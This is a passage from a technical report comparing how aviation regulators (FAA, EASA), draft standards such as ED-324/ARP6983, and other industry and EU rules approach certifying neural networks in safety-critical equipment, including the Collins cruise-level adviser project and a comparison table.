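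### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has started from individual projects instead of general guidance, which Bezzecchi and colleagues, of Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, contrast with EASA's approach. When a design raises a question that existing rules do not cover, the FAA and the applicant record the agreed answer in an issue paper. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA favours small steps, beginning with less critical functions and with networks that no longer learn.

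The FAA also wants evidence about the finished network more than about the way it was developed. In meetings with industry, it described six characteristics for which applicants should set requirements and provide evidence. The door monitor, with its first set of weights, illustrates them:

| Characteristic | Meaning | Door monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the examples | Perfect on all four |
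| Behaviour | What the network does inside and outside its domain | False alarms for a half-open door; a missed disagreement at readings of 3 and 0 |
| Expected error | Error rate in use | 2% false alarms where workers open the door slowly |
| Level of confidence | How well statistics support the output | Four examples are too few to say |
| Sensitivity | Effect of a small change in the input | Changing one reading by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.01 |
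| Data completeness | Whether the examples cover all valid inputs | No, the half-open door is missing |

The network does very well on precision and sensitivity, and a developer who reported only these would miss the false alarms.

A good argument for the FAA's emphasis is that a careful process can still produce a bad network, as SMIRK's developers found when their monitor rejected the construction worker. But tests of a finished product support only modest claims. Aviation rules for large aeroplanes require a failure serious enough for level C to occur less than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and one serious enough for level A less than once in a billion. By the 3/n formula, demonstrating the first rate takes 300,000 hours without a failure, and demonstrating the second would take three billion, which isn't feasible. Evidence about the finished network could therefore make up much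 of the case for certification at levels C and D but not at level A, where developers have always depended on the quality of the process.

The two regulators differ less in practice than this suggests. EASA's objectives include tests of the converted network, and the evidence in the FAA's best-known project included a description of the training.

### Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser

That project is Recommended Cruise Level, a Collins Aerospace function that suggests the best altitude to the pilot. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that Collins deliberately chose a function of low criticality. It is at level D because it only advises the pilot, who makes the decision.

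Collins began with a white paper that had three parts. One described the network's structure, intended use and operational design domain. Another covered the training data, how Collins collected and selected them, and the training procedure, including its tools and settings. The last contained test results to show that the network met its accuracy and reliability requirements.

The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance, a description of the evidence that would satisfy the existing rules. They recorded it in an approved issue paper that applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum standards for types of aircraft equipment. The network received no concessions for being only one component of the software.

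An agreed means of compliance is an important step, but it is not approval of the product. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not give the network's size, its error rate or the accuracy the FAA accepted, so other developers learn what kinds of evidence to prepare but not how good the results must be.

The function is also unusually easy to test. The original algorithm can supply the right answer for as many inputs as the developer likes, much as the lookup tables did for ACAS Xu. As a special allowance, EASA lets the test data for networks of this kind come entirely from an accurate model instead of the real world. A developer can run millions of comparisons with little effort and fill every box in the domain. This isn't possible for a runway detector, because people have to collect and label the images.

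The level D classification depends on the pilot noticing bad advice. EASA warns that people may trust an AI system too much and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough on its own. If a pilot trusts bad advice about cruising altitude, the result is probably some wasted fuel. The case for relying on the pilot to notice would be much weaker if the pilot had two seconds to follow the advice.

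Daedalean, the Swiss company that worked with EASA on generalisation, makes PilotEye, which detects other aircraft in camera images. PilotEye is a harder test because no existing algorithm can supply the right answers for this task. Its certification was due by the end of 2025, but no approval appears to have been announced. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals of machine learning by the same date. A delay does not show that the network failed, since certification projects often run late for other reasons.

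### The draft aviation standard

The two regulators could avoid separate sets of rules by accepting a common standard, as they did with DO-178C. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on one since 2019. It will be called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe.

Like EASA's guidance, the draft follows a W-shaped process. It introduces the "machine learning constituent", a unit consisting of one or more networks and the processing of their data. Developers apply the new standard to this unit and the existing standards to the software and hardware that run it. They must also check that the network keeps its performance when it is moved to the actual system, which they cannot do by examining the software or hardware separately.

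The first version covers only networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment, and only levels C and D. A developer cannot use the standard if the safety assessment gives a higher level, A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the regulators, could not agree on guidance for those levels.

In the committee's presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE also treat a network's errors as systematic. They say a deployed network is software and is either correct or incorrect, while the hardware that runs it can fail at random. But they also equate safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error, so a "correct" network is one whose errors stay within the agreed limit. If that limit is an average over all conditions, a runway detector that fails whenever there is snow could still count as correct.

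Publication has been delayed. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and that August the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The document with worked use cases is due in June 2027.

EASA had worried that its rules would be ready before the standard, and NPA 2025-07 did come out first. The FAA objects that the draft standard concentrates on the development process. Unless both regulators accept the standard, manufacturers may have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same network.

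### Other industries

The current edition of IEC 61508 has no requirements for training data. It advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC's 2024 technical report on AI in safety functions gives guidance, and the draft ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn such guidance into requirements.

For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds AI to the existing standards for faults in electronics and for hazards that arise without a fault. It covers the choice of AI technology, the dataset life cycle, testing, and an assurance argument. The developer derives the network's safety requirements from the vehicle's, so a braking system and a parking aid can have different error limits.

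ISO/TS 24971-2:2026 explains how to apply ISO 14971, the general risk-management standard for medical devices, to machine learning. It treats problems such as biased or incomplete data as possible causes of harm. Under ISO 14971, manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so a device that makes errors can be acceptable if its medical benefit is large enough, a trade-off with no close equivalent in aircraft.

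### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI across industries. Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and the developer must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act does not define "appropriate" with a number, and a single number would make little sense for a law that covers both recruitment software and medical devices. Developers will therefore depend on technical standards for the details.

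These duties were due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the type of system. An amending law has postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Articles 10 and 15 of the Act do not apply directly to aircraft, but Article 108 changes the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules take these articles into account. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the part of the Act that contains them.

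### How the regimes compare

None of these regimes sets a general limit on a network's error rate or a minimum number of examples for each condition. The developer has to propose these figures, and any outside body that certifies the product has to decide whether they are good enough.

| Regime | Structure | Training data | Tests | Where it sets no number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Design and code traceable to requirements at levels A to C | Nothing specific | Tests of every requirement, with structural coverage at levels A to C | A network's error rate |
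| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | A description and recorded choices | Complete, representative, correctly labelled and traceable | A separate test set, used again after conversion; a generalisation bound | Acceptable error, the size of the bound, stability and conversion tolerance |
| FAA | A description, in the Collins project | Coverage of all valid inputs | Evidence of the deployed network's error, confidence and sensitivity | Limits agreed project by project |
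| Draft ED-324/ARP6983 | A defined architecture for the constituent | Quality criteria and three data sets | Checks of the trained network and of its performance in the actual system | Performance thresholds, which come from the system's requirements |
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Design methods that depend on the SIL | Nothing specific | Test methods that depend on the SIL | A network's error rate, although each SIL has a target for the whole safety function |
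| ISO/PAS 8800 | Reasons for the choice of AI technology | Requirements and checks throughout the dataset's life | Tests against safety requirements derived from the vehicle's | Acceptable error |
| ISO/TS 24971-2 | Part of the risk analysis | Bias and gaps treated as possible causes of harm | Evidence that measures to reduce risk work | Acceptable risk, which the manufacturer defines |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Design choices that affect the data | Relevant, representative and as complete and error-free as possible | Appropriate accuracy and robustness, with the accuracy stated to users | "Appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" |
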